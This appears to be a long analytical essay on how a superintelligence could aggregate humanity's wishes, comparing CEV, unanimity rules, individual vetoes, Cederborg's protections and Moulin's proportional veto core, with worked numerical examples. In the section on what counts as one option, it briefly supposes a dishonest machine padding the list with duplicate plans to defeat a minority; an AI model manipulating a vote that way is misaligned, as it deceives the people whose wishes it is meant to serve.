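Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence (strong agreement among people's extrapolated wishes) than to create it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. He thinks this probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but he doesn't think it justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake. The system needs less agreement to steer humanity away from a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, it should leave their options open. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely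 instead of guessing.

One crude way to quantify this asymmetry, which is not Yudkowsky's, is to count every loss five times and act only if the gains are still larger. Without any payments, option A in the example of 100 people fails easily, while option B passes with gains of 99 against a weighted loss of 5. B would fail only if the one person who loses under it lost more than 19.8. If losses counted just once, this rule would add up everyone's welfare, and as the weight on losses grows without limit, it becomes a veto for anyone who would lose. CEV lies somewhere in between, but Yudkowsky gives no figure for the weight, and he calls his measures of muddle and predictability ad hoc.

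Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't give each person a veto. Arbital's outline refers to what "most" people would want, and says that a small group should prevail if it strongly opposes something the others would gain little from, such as cruelty to animals. It also gives the example of two people who ask for juice when only one kind can be brought. If no juice suits both, strict unanimity might leave them with none. The outline instead suggests finding one that the first likes and the second is lukewarm about, then flipping a coin or something similar to decide who wins.

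Under CEV, an objection must also survive extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper can't claim to act on Fred's behalf once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. But he says a superintelligence needs different precautions, so under CEV the system could follow the wishes of an imagined, wiser Fred while the real Fred protested. If a unanimity rule were applied to stated wishes, Fred's protest would stop the system.

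CEV's extra caution can also conflict with unanimity. Stopping people from destroying cheesecakes is itself an action, and strict unanimity would require the consent of the people who want to destroy them. A low bar for prevention therefore lets some people use the machine to restrain others. This may be a good thing. If people's wishes didn't cohere on whether to protect an unpopular group, a superintelligence that needed everyone's consent to intervene would have to leave the group's neighbours free to attack it unless the attackers agreed to be stopped.

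### Who gains from the baseline

The example of the unpopular group points to a more general objection, which Rae (1975) pressed against Buchanan and Tullock in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*. In their model, external costs vanish under unanimity because nobody will vote for their own harm. But people can also be harmed by what a group fails to do. Some policy is always in force, even if that policy is to do nothing. If one person wants a factory's smoke banned and another wants it allowed, one of them has to live under a policy they reject. Rae concludes that government by everyone's consent is logically unattainable.

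Unanimity therefore favours whoever prefers the baseline. In Rae's example, it entitles a man to keep his "twenty-seventh fur coat" when the alternative is to feed somebody else's sick child. The child's parents can't take the coat or outvote him.

Defenders of unanimity would again appeal to compensation. *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of a smoking factory, where the residents can agree to be taxed to pay for cleaner equipment or pool their money to buy the factory. If no such arrangement could win everyone's consent even when bargaining is free, the chapter says the harm is "only apparent and not real". Rae calls this incorrect, and he seems to be right, because residents who can't afford the factory still breathe its smoke.

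Free bargaining would not help them either, and it wouldn't help the parents of the sick child if they have nothing that the coat's owner wants. The ninety-nine people could compensate the loser under option B only because they had something to hand over. Under unanimity, what people can obtain depends on what they already have and what they are already entitled to. The residents have to pay the factory because the baseline allows smoke. If the baseline were clean air, the factory would have to pay them.

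Wicksell saw part of this problem. He thought that taxation by consent was fair only if people started from a just distribution of property, because "It would be absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole." But a just distribution may require taking from the rich, who would veto it. Filoso says that Wicksell never resolved this conflict and that his successors each gave up one of the two requirements. The economist Richard Musgrave would let the state redistribute without unanimous consent. Buchanan kept unanimous consent but applied it to the choice of a constitution, where people agree on rules before they know how the rules will affect them.

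Buchanan's solution may be attractive for a superintelligence because humanity would need to agree only once, on how the machine should make decisions. But people choosing that rule would already know a good deal about their own positions. Someone who owns a large share of the world's land, for example, can guess how a majority might vote on land reform. Some baseline would also have to apply until everyone agreed on a rule.

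A very bad baseline causes the opposite problem. Unanimity can then permit terrible plans, because people will consent to almost anything better than the baseline. Glassmann and Sauermann report an argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Kersting that a weak person facing a strong and aggressive one would probably accept even an oppressive contract if it protected them from cruelty. If humanity came to rely on a superintelligence for food and medicine, and the baseline were that it switched itself off, nearly any plan that kept it running would count as a Pareto improvement, including one that handed most of the world to a few people.

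One response is to make existing policies depend on consent too. On Rae's reading, Wicksell required near-unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it, so a programme that lost support would lapse. The American politician John C. Calhoun wanted a veto that worked against policies already in force, such as the federal tariff he had opposed on behalf of South Carolina in 1828. These versions change the baseline from the current policy to no policy, which shifts the advantage from people who like the current policy to people who would do well without one.

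Lowering the threshold slightly would make paralysis less likely, but Rae thinks it also gives up what made unanimity special. If the ideal is that nobody should live under a decision they reject, then a rule requiring everyone but one to agree differs only in degree from majority rule or even dictatorship. Wicksell's seven-eighths rule would let 88 people overrule 12. One can still defend that rule, or CEV, on the grounds that it keeps total costs low, but not on the grounds that everyone has consented.

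But a strict rule would probably block almost everything if the superintelligence couldn't compensate people. In a footnote, Rae shows that the chance of harming nobody shrinks quickly as a population grows. If a plan has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of harming each of eight billion people, the chance that it harms nobody is about 1 in 3,000.

### Unanimity in practice

Groups sometimes decide by consensus without breaking up. Rae observes that this tends to happen where each member is indispensable, as in a marriage, a cartel or an alliance of roughly equal powers. He includes the European Economic Community of his day, especially after its members' Luxembourg Accords of 1966. If one member's departure would deprive the others of the benefits of cooperating, they have a strong reason to accommodate that member. Nation states differ because they can repress dissenters, tolerate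 them or find other people to cooperate with.

A superintelligence would be even further from the conditions in which consensus sustains itself. It could carry out most projects without any particular person's help, so nobody could protect themselves by threatening to withhold it. People's vetoes would last only if the designers had built them in securely.

Votes on taxes are the closest real cases to Wicksell's proposal. Thomas traces Wicksell's theory to a Swedish tradition in which farmers could veto new taxes, although they were otherwise unrepresented in parliament. Filoso reports that sixteen American states now require a supermajority to raise taxes, including two thirds in California and three quarters in Arkansas. But these thresholds apply only to revenue, whereas Wicksell wanted legislators to judge a tax together with the spending it would fund. Under the American rules, a minority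 can block a tax without making that comparison, so problems with those rules wouldn't tell us much about how Wicksell's would perform.

A laboratory experiment by Glassmann and Sauermann gives a cleaner comparison. They divided 288 people, nearly all students at the University of Cologne, into groups of three. Half the groups decided by majority rule and half by unanimity. In each of 15 rounds, a group received 20 points and voted on how many to contribute to a project it shared with three other groups. Each point that any of the four groups contributed earned half a point for every group.

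This set each group's own interest against the common interest. If all four groups contributed everything, each earned 40 points, and if none contributed, each kept its 20. But a group that kept its points while the other three contributed everything earned 50. The members of a group could communicate only by voting. Under majority rule, they voted until two of them named the same contribution, and under unanimity, until all three did.

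Groups that decided by unanimity contributed less on average, and so earned less. Their sessions also took about 70 minutes rather than 60. Glassmann and Sauermann conclude that majority rule can do better on both of Buchanan and Tullock's costs, so there isn't always a trade-off between them. They had argued beforehand that either selfish or generous members could prevail under unanimity, depending on who is most willing to hold out.

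This is a problem for the claim that unanimity always produces more welfare, but the experiment isn't quite a fair test of that claim. It required unanimity within each group of three, while the benefits of cooperation depended on all four groups. If all twelve people had voted on one joint plan, they could have agreed to contribute everything and earned twice as much as by contributing nothing. The result is more relevant to a world in which each country decides unanimously what to contribute to a global project than to one in which all of humanity votes on the project together.

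A superintelligence might also remove some of the difference. It would certainly eliminate the extra ten minutes, and it might prevent any lower contributions caused by misunderstandings between people who couldn't talk to each other. But the three members of a group always earned the same number of points, so they weren't haggling over shares and didn't need to hide how much they stood to gain. If the unanimous groups contributed less because their least cooperative members held out, a machine that read everyone's wishes perfectly would still have to deal with those members.

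In one respect, the Cologne experiment tested unanimity under easier conditions than it would face in the real world. Each group had to keep voting until it agreed, so nobody could win by letting the talks fail. When there is a baseline to fall back on, a person who prefers it to every proposal has no reason to give way, however easy the bargaining is.

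## Individual vetoes, and limiting them to effects on the veto-holder

Giving everyone a veto over every action is equivalent to requiring unanimity, because a single objection blocks any action. It therefore has the same drawbacks, including the bias towards people who like the baseline.

Giving every individual a veto might even permit nothing at all. Cederborg claims in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, somebody among billions of people will consider the outcome worse than having no AI. A commenter on the essay replied with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a machine can make 20 more. The fanatic dislikes a heretic getting an extra cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If the machine gives him 11 and each heretic one, he gains 11, loses 9 and ends up 2 ahead, so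 everybody is better off.

Cederborg answers with the example of Bob, who thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob would rather have no AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the fate of the world, and offering him other benefits doesn't change his mind. If even one heretic objects to the punishment, no AI can satisfy them both. The commenter put the chance that people like Bob rule out every Pareto improvement at only 20 per cent, partly because they might change their minds under extrapolation. But if one person in a billion is like Bob, all eight of them would have to change their minds.

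Unlike an unrestricted veto, a limited veto would let people block only some of what the superintelligence does to them, and would leave everything else to another decision rule. In the earlier example of 100 people, 99 gain from option B and one loses. A limited veto would let that person stop B if it would flood their house, but not if they lose only because they dislike how the other 99 would live.

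### Why people might need a say over themselves

John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that others may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to somebody else. An example from Cederborg's essay shows what can happen without such a limit. Dave likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else on Earth would like him to stop being the kind of person who enjoys it, and a superintelligence could change this about him with no side effects. Nobody thinks the change would violate his rights, and everybody feels equally strongly about it.

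Under majority rule, the superintelligence would alter Dave's mind. It would do the same under a nine-tenths rule, or if it added up everyone's welfare. Unanimity would protect him, but it would also let him block a vaccine or a power station. A veto limited to changes to his own mind would protect him without letting him block either.

The harm principle doesn't by itself give people a veto over whatever harms them, though. It is a rule about when others may interfere, and many harms don't give the victim a right to forbid what caused them. If a rival gets the job you wanted, you are worse off, but you have no right to block the hiring.

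Robert Nozick's idea of rights as side constraints comes closer to a veto. A side constraint limits what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of breaking it. If altering Dave would stop a criminal from altering five other people, a side constraint would still forbid it. A veto works like a side constraint that the protected person can lift, as patients do when they agree to surgery. This avoids one problem with entrenched rights, which is that designers can't list goods that don't exist yet. Someone with a veto over their own mind can decide about each new way of changing it when it appears.

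Cederborg's own argument, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, is that a superintelligence that takes its goals from eight billion people will end up with preferences about Steve, an ordinary man with no special influence over it. Other people will determine those preferences, because Steve's wishes are one set among billions. If the superintelligence ends up wanting to hurt him, he will have little power to stop it.

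Shielding Steve's body and mind would not be enough to protect him. *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, also by Cederborg, describes an AI that never reads Steve's mind or affects anything he does or experiences. It could still create minds that Steve would care about and hurt them without telling him. Designers could forbid that too, but a list of forbidden attacks has the same gaps as a list of entrenched rights. Cederborg concludes that Steve's protection has to start when the AI adopts its preferences about him.

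Cederborg argues by analogy that an AI could understand humanity properly and still hurt Steve. If a man called Gregg wants to upload his mind and discard his body, an AI that helps him will kill all his cells without having misunderstood him. A group is likewise a different kind of thing from its members, so an AI could do what the group wants and still be terrible for people in it. The analogy is imperfect, because cells have no wishes and a group's wishes have to come from its members. But the case of Dave supports the same point without the analogy, since the AI that alters him is not mistaken about what everyone else wants.

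### Cederborg's rule

Under Cederborg's rule, the system ignores a preference about Steve unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- the preference amounts to concern for Steve's wellbeing
- Steve would approve if the system took the preference into account.

Everyone whose wishes the system consults gets the same protection.

Cederborg proposed the rule to fix a version of CEV in which delegates represent everyone and bargain as though chance would settle the final vote. Suppose a few fanatics want the system to hurt everybody else as badly as possible. If each victim would lose a million units, and a victim's delegate sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of this happening, the expected loss is 1,000 units. The delegate would then accept a certain loss of 900 to make the fanatics drop their demand. Under Cederborg's rule, the system ignores the demand, because it doesn't express concern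 for the victims and the victims don't approve of counting it, so the fanatics have nothing to trade. The system would ignore the demands of the mildly cruel 51 per cent for the same reason.

However, Cederborg's rule restricts which wishes count, not what the system does. Suppose most people want a reservoir, and the best site is Steve's valley. Their wish is about water, not Steve, so it counts in full, and the system may flood his home if the decision rule permits it. A veto over actions that affect his home would let him stop the reservoir. Cederborg's rule protects people from hostile wishes, whereas a veto over actions could also protect them from harm that nobody intends.

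The condition about wellbeing looks like the weakest part of the rule. Suppose Dave's neighbours want to change him because they believe that cracking his knuckles will ruin his joints. Their wish counts as concern for his wellbeing, so the system may consider it whether or not Dave approves, and billions of well-meaning people could outvote him. Mill's principle would protect Dave from them. An inquisitor who sincerely believes that pain saves souls might claim the same exemption, although Cederborg says that the rule deals with the fanatics on essentially any common-sense reading of its terms, and few people would describe torture as concern for the victim.

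Designers could drop that condition and require Steve's approval for every wish about him. But then a wish to help a newborn baby would count only if the system could determine what the baby would approve of. For adults, "would approve" could mean either stated or extrapolated approval.

The rule would also change criminal justice. If Steve has killed someone, the victim's family may want him to suffer for it. The system would ignore that wish because it is about Steve, doesn't come from concern for him, and presumably doesn't have his approval. The family's wish to be safe still counts because it is about themselves, so the system could lock Steve up to protect them, but not as retribution. People who believe in retribution would call this unjust.

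Cederborg claims only that some protection of this kind is necessary. A design can include it and still be terrible. On this view, the idea is mainly useful for rejecting designs that clearly lack it, which doesn't require resolving every borderline case. That is reasonable, but whoever builds a superintelligence will have to settle those cases somehow.

### Eight expected deaths

If each person can veto any action that affects them, one person can block nearly every large action, because nearly every large action affects everyone. For example, a new source of energy changes the climate and the price of fuel, and a treatment for ageing changes rents, pensions and perhaps what people expect of a marriage. Either could also kill people if it went wrong.

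If a project gave each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-billion chance of death, it would kill eight people on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the average person already runs the same risk about every four seconds. But a risk of death clearly affects the person who bears it, so all eight billion people would have standing to object, and the limited veto would be equivalent to unanimity rule for this project. For there to be even a 50 per cent chance that nobody objects, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

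Counting only the net effect on each person helps a little. Suppose the project also cures a disease that would otherwise kill one in 10,000 of the people who can catch it. Those people gain far more safety than they lose, so they no longer have a veto. But immune people still lose slightly, and if one person in a thousand is immune, any one of eight million people can block the cure. People who could catch the disease also can't refuse the trade, even if they would rather risk the disease. The machine may then impose a risk on them for their own good, which is hard to reconcile with Mill's principle.

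Rae's point that inaction can harm people also applies to individual vetoes. But if vetoes covered inaction, a patient could veto being left untreated while an immune person vetoed making the cure, and the machine would have no permitted option. So the designers have to exempt either action or inaction from vetoes, and exempting inaction gives the sick less protection than the healthy.

### Who draws the line, and what gets through

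The simplest repair is a threshold of harm. A person might be able to veto an action only if it raises their own risk of death by at least one in a million. Nobody could then veto the project with eight expected deaths, but nobody could veto a project just below the threshold either, with almost 8,000 expected deaths. A superintelligence might also take a great many actions whose small risks add up.

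| Number of actions, each with a one-in-a-billion risk | Total risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 8 million |

No single action in the table reaches the threshold. Designers could instead limit the total risk imposed on each person over a lifetime. But with a limit of one in a million, the machine would reach it after 1,000 such actions, and everyone could then veto any action that posed even the slightest risk to them.

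Whether anyone's risk crosses the threshold also depends on how well the machine can predict who will die. If it can't tell which eight people will die, everyone's risk is one in a billion and nobody can object. If it can, each of the eight faces near-certain death and has a veto. This may be an advantage, because the machine could then protect those eight people and carry on. But it also gives anyone who wants to avoid vetoes a reason to keep the machine from identifying them.

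Somebody would also have to set thresholds for other harms, and it is hard to say how much noise is as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of death. If a majority sets them, it can treat harms that fall mostly on a minority as trivial. If the designers set them, their opinions about what matters bind everyone. The designers might ignore harm caused by price changes, on the grounds that buyers gain what sellers lose when a price falls. That would allow ordinary competition to continue, but it would also let the superintelligence put a whole town out of work without anyone there having a veto.

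Compensation is another way to allow small risks. Nozick saw that a ban on imposing any risk would forbid far too much, and compensation was central to his answer. He thought people who ban a risky activity to protect themselves should compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages. In the case of the cure, this would discourage the immune from objecting. But if everyone else can catch the disease, their objection would lead to about 800,000 deaths, and nobody can compensate the dead. Nozick also denied that compensation makes every violation acceptable, because people would live in fear if others could assault them and simply pay for it. That fear would be reasonable if a superintelligence could afford to pay for anything it did.

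The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting what belongs to someone. A property rule gives the owner a veto, because nobody may take the thing unless the owner agrees to a price. A liability rule lets others take it without the owner's agreement if they pay a price set by a court or other authority.

If the authority values a life at $10 million, the compensation for a one-in-a-billion risk of death is one cent. Under a liability rule, the project can go ahead if everyone is paid a cent, or $80 million in total. Under a property rule, any one of eight billion people can block the project by refusing the cent, out of conviction or to hold out for more money.

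A sensible-looking division, with each person's body and mind under a property rule and noise, pollution and very small risks under a liability rule, would still need the threshold. A very small risk of death is also a threat to the body and mind, so somebody would have to decide when a risk is small enough for the liability rule to apply. People exposed to risks below the threshold would now be compensated, however.

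Under a liability rule, others can impose a risk on someone without consent if they pay compensation, so most of the power belongs to whoever sets the amount. A superintelligence could in principle set it better than a court, because it could work out how much would leave each person no worse off. But some people would sincerely refuse the risk at any price. If the superintelligence respects their refusal, they have a veto again. If it caps the compensation, they lose something they consider priceless for a payment they consider far too small.

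Someone has to set thresholds and prices. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch instead looks for a boundary that already exists in the world. He divides the world at each moment into a living system's insides (V), its actions (A), its perceptions (P) and its environment (E). The actions and perceptions form the boundary. It is intact if the environment affects the insides only through perception, and the insides affect the environment only through action.

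Critch measures how far influence from outside bypasses perception and calls the result infiltration. If V′ and A′ are the insides and actions a moment later, infiltration at that moment is the conditional mutual information

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P).

Infiltration measures how much knowing the environment would improve a prediction of a person's next internal state and actions, for someone who already knows the person's current internal state, actions and perceptions. If it is zero, the environment has affected the person only through perception. Persuading Steve to have an operation therefore involves no infiltration, but making him want one by sending a signal to an electrode in his brain does. Critch combines the measurements from different times, for example by averaging them.

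Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision process working, and that process leads Bailey to open up too, Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary. This resembles a veto, because whether a crossing is acceptable depends on the other party's decision process.

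A line of this kind is attractive for a divided humanity because, Critch speculates, very different beings could agree on it more easily than on most preferences. It relies on widely meaningful concepts such as information and causation. But Critch expects real boundaries to be only approximate. Radio waves and stray particles pass through people all the time, so somebody has to decide how much infiltration is too much. A one-in-a-billion chance of death would probably add very little to an average, so the project with eight expected deaths would pass unless the limit were extremely strict.

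Boundaries also allow anything that reaches people through their senses. A superintelligence could bankrupt Steve, surround him with a culture he hates or talk him out of his religion without any infiltration. It could also let him die of a disease it knows how to cure.

Critch has a matching measure, exfiltration, for information that leaves a person other than through their actions. *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* equates limits on exfiltration with privacy and the absence of mind-reading. Such limits are a problem for CEV, because a superintelligence that scanned people's brains to learn their extrapolated wishes would cross the boundaries it was supposed to respect, unless each person first gave permission. Anyone who refused would keep their privacy, but the system would know less about what they wanted.

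### When Steve cares most about something else

Steve may care more about his children or his faith than about his own body. A veto that covers only his body and mind would then leave out what matters most to him, but a veto that covers everything he cares about will conflict with other people's vetoes. Cederborg gives the example of a historical monument that Steve badly wants an AI to treat in one way. Other people may care about it just as deeply. If Steve forbids the AI to leave the monument in ruins and Ana forbids the AI to rebuild it, the AI has no permitted option.

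Cederborg avoids the contradiction by giving each person influence over the preferences the machine adopts about that person, not over what happens in the world. One person's protection then never conflicts with another's. But the machine may treat the monument in a way that makes Steve wish there were no AI, even though it doesn't want to hurt him.

Children are a harder case than monuments because they have interests of their own. Suppose Steve's two-year-old daughter needs a blood transfusion and his religion forbids it. She can't use a veto herself. If Steve uses it for her, he has power over an effect on somebody else, and she may die. If the machine decides what is good for her, Steve has no say in what happens to his own daughter. Cederborg's rule doesn't settle the matter, because it counts both a stranger's wish that she have the transfusion and Steve's wish that she not have it.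 The stranger is concerned for her wellbeing, and so is Steve, who sincerely fears for her soul. Choosing between their wishes requires another decision rule, and under majority rule the strangers would probably win.

The rule gives Steve some protection against attacks through those he loves. If Bob wants the machine to create and torture minds because this would hurt Steve, his wish is about Steve and the system ignores it. But if Bob just enjoys the thought of such minds in pain, his wish isn't obviously about Steve. The minds would need protection of their own, and the rule covers only the people from whom the system takes its goals, which excludes minds that don't exist yet.

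Faith also makes it harder to say which actions affect the veto-holder. Suppose a woman believes that God will punish the whole town, including her, if her neighbours work on the Sabbath. If the superintelligence relies on its own judgement of the danger, it overrules her religion, but if it relies on hers, she can veto her neighbours' Sabbath work. Limiting vetoes to a few plainly private matters would not remove every conflict either, because the economist Amartya Sen proved that even very small spheres of personal control can conflict with what everybody prefers.

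Bob could similarly say that living under an AI that lets heretics go unpunished injures his faith, and he might mean it. A veto broad enough to protect everyone's faith would then let him block any AI that refused to punish heretics.

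## Vetoes for groups in proportion to their size

A rule can also give vetoes to groups and let larger groups block more options. The economist Hervé Moulin developed one such rule, the proportional veto, in two papers published in 1981 and 1982. It lets 40 per cent of the voters rule out roughly the 40 per cent of options they like least, which protects large minorities from a hostile majority. One person among eight billion can usually rule out nothing, and no one person can stop everything.

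Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, state Moulin's condition for n voters and m options. A group G can block an option x if there is a set P of options that every member of G prefers to x, and

|P|/m > 1 − |G|/n.

A group can veto option x only if the share of options that all its members prefer to x is larger than the share of voters outside the group. A group with 40 per cent of the voters must therefore agree that more than 60 per cent of the options are better than x.

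In the earlier example of 100 people, the forty who lose under A prefer all three of the other options to it, and 0.75 exceeds 0.60, so they can block A. The one person who loses under B prefers only S and C to it, and 0.50 does not exceed 0.99, so that person cannot block B. The sixty prefer A and B to C, and 0.50 exceeds 0.40, so they can block C. Everybody prefers C to the baseline S, so all hundred can block S. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can block, which in this example is only B.

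The rule uses only rankings, so it is a coincidence that B also has the largest sum of utilities. If each of the forty lost just 0.1 under A, A would have the largest sum, but thirty-nine of them could still block it.

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, also give the number of options a group can rule out. It is m|G|/n, rounded up, minus one. For 100 people and four options:

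| Size of group | Options it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 0 |
| 26 to 50 | 1 |
| 51 to 75 | 2 |
| 76 to 100 | 3 |

Unlike unanimity and supermajority rules, the proportional veto doesn't favour the baseline. An objection removes one option, and the superintelligence then does one of the others. So Bob, who would rather have no AI than one that spares heretics, can't hold out for no AI. But a minority that dislikes every proposal can't hold out for the baseline either.

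Moulin proved that at least one option always survives, and that any rule that treats voters alike and gives groups more blocking power than this will sometimes leave none. A simpler procedure, proposed by Dennis Mueller in 1978, helps explain why an option is left. Each person proposes an option, and the status quo is added to the list. Each person in turn then strikes out the remaining option they like least. Because there is one more option than people, exactly one survives, and it is nobody's least favourite.

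The result of Mueller's procedure can depend on who goes first. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this by letting everyone strike at once. Suppose each option starts with 100 points, and each person removes one point a minute from the remaining option they like least. In the example, the sixty start on S and the forty start on A. S runs out of points after 1 minute 40 seconds, and the sixty move on to C. A runs out after two and a half minutes and C after about three, which leaves B with more than 99 points.

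Whether minorities should have this much power depends on what the group is choosing. Ianovski and Kondratev describe 60 people who rank *a* above *b* above *c*, and 40 who rank *b* above *c* above *a*. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because 60 per cent of the public would constantly challenge *b*. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* probably won't stop the violence. Decisions about what a superintelligence does seem more like the settlement case, since it wouldn't need a majority's cooperation to get things done.

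### Deciding what is acceptable

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts Moulin's rule to decide which options society should consent to, and leaves the final choice among them for later. With a superintelligence, people would set the limits and the machine would choose within them. Each voter says how much they like each option and which ones they find acceptable. All of the options may pass, or none of them may.

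They give three reasons for withholding consent from an option: too few people approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Requiring majority approval addresses the first. But it treats a cohesive minority with a strong shared objection the same as an equal number of people who mildly dislike the option and agree on nothing else.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues propose the Disapproval Veto Core, which keeps Moulin's condition and also requires that nobody in the blocking group approves of the option. Suppose everyone in the example approves of whatever leaves them no worse off than S. The forty can still block A, but the sixty can no longer block C because they approve of it. Nobody can block S. So S, B and C all receive consent.

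The same rule can be described as a game in which everyone has an equal budget for paying to remove options. With 100 people and four options, each person can pay to remove 0.04 of an option. The forty can pay for 1.6 options, which is enough to remove A, while the person who loses under B can't afford to remove anything. Dong and colleagues prove that an option fails exactly when every way of spending the budgets that spares it is unstable, because some group that disapproves of the option could always move its own money so that each member's worst surviving option improves, whatever everyone else does.

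Moulin's original rule can select an option that nobody approves of. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose among three plans and a fourth option, D, which none of them approves of. Each person approves of two plans and dislikes the third even more than D, and that third plan is different for each of them. With four options and three voters, each person can rule out one option. Together they rule out all three plans, so D wins, although two of the three people approved of each plan. Dong and colleagues give the general case, in which one person's objection can remove a plan that everyone else accepts.

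The Disapproval Veto Core doesn't solve this problem, since it only makes blocking harder. Doubling everyone's budget would solve it, because any option that more than half of the voters reject would then fail, but it would also double the power of every small group. Another odd effect is that an option can gain consent because more opponents turn up. The newcomers shrink the blocking group's share of the electorate, and they can't make up the loss if they disagree with the group about what is better.

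Dong and colleagues' preferred rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, compares the group with the people who approve of the option instead of with all voters. If s people approve of x, a group that disapproves of it can block it when

|G|/s > 1 − |P|/m.

An option with no approvers always fails. Opponents who join later don't change s, so they can't make a failing option pass. The table shows the share of options that a group can exclude however everyone else votes.

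| Group's share of voters | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the approval-weighted rule rejects D and all three plans. That seems better than imposing D on them, but a superintelligence would then need a baseline after all.

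Dong and colleagues add a final step, based on majority comparisons, to exclude options when a clearly better one exists. If any options have everyone's approval, this step rejects all the others. In the example of 100 people, everyone approves of S and C, so B fails because one person doesn't approve of it, just as it would under unanimity rule. If doing nothing is on the list and everyone approves of it, the final step limits the superintelligence to actions that nobody rejects. Designers who want a less strict rule should probably leave this step out.

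Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. In CoVal, people ranked four AI responses to ethical prompts and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The political data come from surveys about real elections. The kidney data show which of 100 simulated patients each of 301 people would approve as a recipient, inferred from that person's stated priorities. In the Moral Machine data, the voters are 137 countries and the candidates are 100 randomly generated policies for self-driving cars. Each synthetic election has 50 voters and five candidates.

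| Dataset | Instances | Disapproval Veto Core accepts an option that fewer than half approve of | Majority approval accepts an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Some of these failures are severe. In the median political instance, the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core accepted had 4 per cent approval. The approval-weighted rule never failed in either way, but its definition guarantees that, so the experiments are more useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail. Those figures partly reflect how the data were made. The patients and policies were random, and many people in the political surveys ranked only their favourites, although vetoes depend on what people like least. Dong and colleagues also assume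 that voters tell the truth.

### Objectors with little in common

A minority can use a proportional veto only if it is large enough for the number of options. A million people are one in 8,000 of humanity, so they can't block anything unless there are more than 8,000 options.

They also need to agree on what would be better. Suppose 100 people rank 100 options, and six of them put A fifth from the bottom, with the same four options below it. All six prefer the other 95 options to A, and 0.95 exceeds 0.94, so they can block it. Suppose instead that twenty people put A fifth from the bottom, but no option is below A in more than one of their rankings. All twenty prefer only 19 options to A, and 0.19 is well below 0.80. Neither the twenty nor any smaller group among them can block A, even though they rank it as low as the six did and there are more than three times as many of them.

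This could easily happen with a global project. A fishing village, a religious order and the last speakers of a language might all dread the same plan for unrelated reasons, and disagree about what would be worse.

Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, find a related problem when the result is an order of priority, as it might be for a superintelligence with many projects. In their example, two of five voters put options b and d in their bottom two places but disagree about which is worse. Because they disagree, they can't keep either option out of first place, and b and d can end up first and second. Micha and Kizilkaya's stronger rule lets a group object to a set of options and limits how many of those options can rank near the top. This helps groups that nearly agree, but probably not twenty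 people who share only one complaint.

### What counts as one option

The number of options determines how close the proportional veto is to majority rule or to individual vetoes. With two options, a group needs more than half of the voters to block either one, which is majority rule. With more options than voters, each person can block at least one. A superintelligence could easily give each of eight billion people a veto by writing eight billion and one plans. But if a thousand of those plans would alter Dave's mind, he could block only one of them by himself.

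Duplicates can change the result too. Suppose the superintelligence lists several versions of A that differ only in details nobody cares about.

| Versions of A | Options in total | The forty can rule out | The sixty can rule out | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | A and B |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | A |

Three versions of A are enough to defeat the forty, although nobody's preferences have changed. A dishonest machine could add versions on purpose, but even a faithful one has to decide whether building a dam in March and building it in April are two options or one. Merging exact duplicates wouldn't settle this, because people rarely regard two plans as exactly equivalent.

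Another approach gives options different weights, so that P's share of the total weight replaces its share of the number of options. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) does this for statements written by a language model, weighting each by how likely the model is to produce it. If the model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority 1 per cent of the time, a small minority can block the insults.

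But the weights given to the options can decide the outcome. Suppose half the voters prefer one option and half prefer another. If the options' weights are 51 and 49 per cent, only the heavier option survives, and swapping the weights swaps the winner. Chooi and colleagues say the weights must be broadly acceptable to the voters. People who disagree about what a superintelligence should do may well disagree about the weights too, and would need another rule to choose them.

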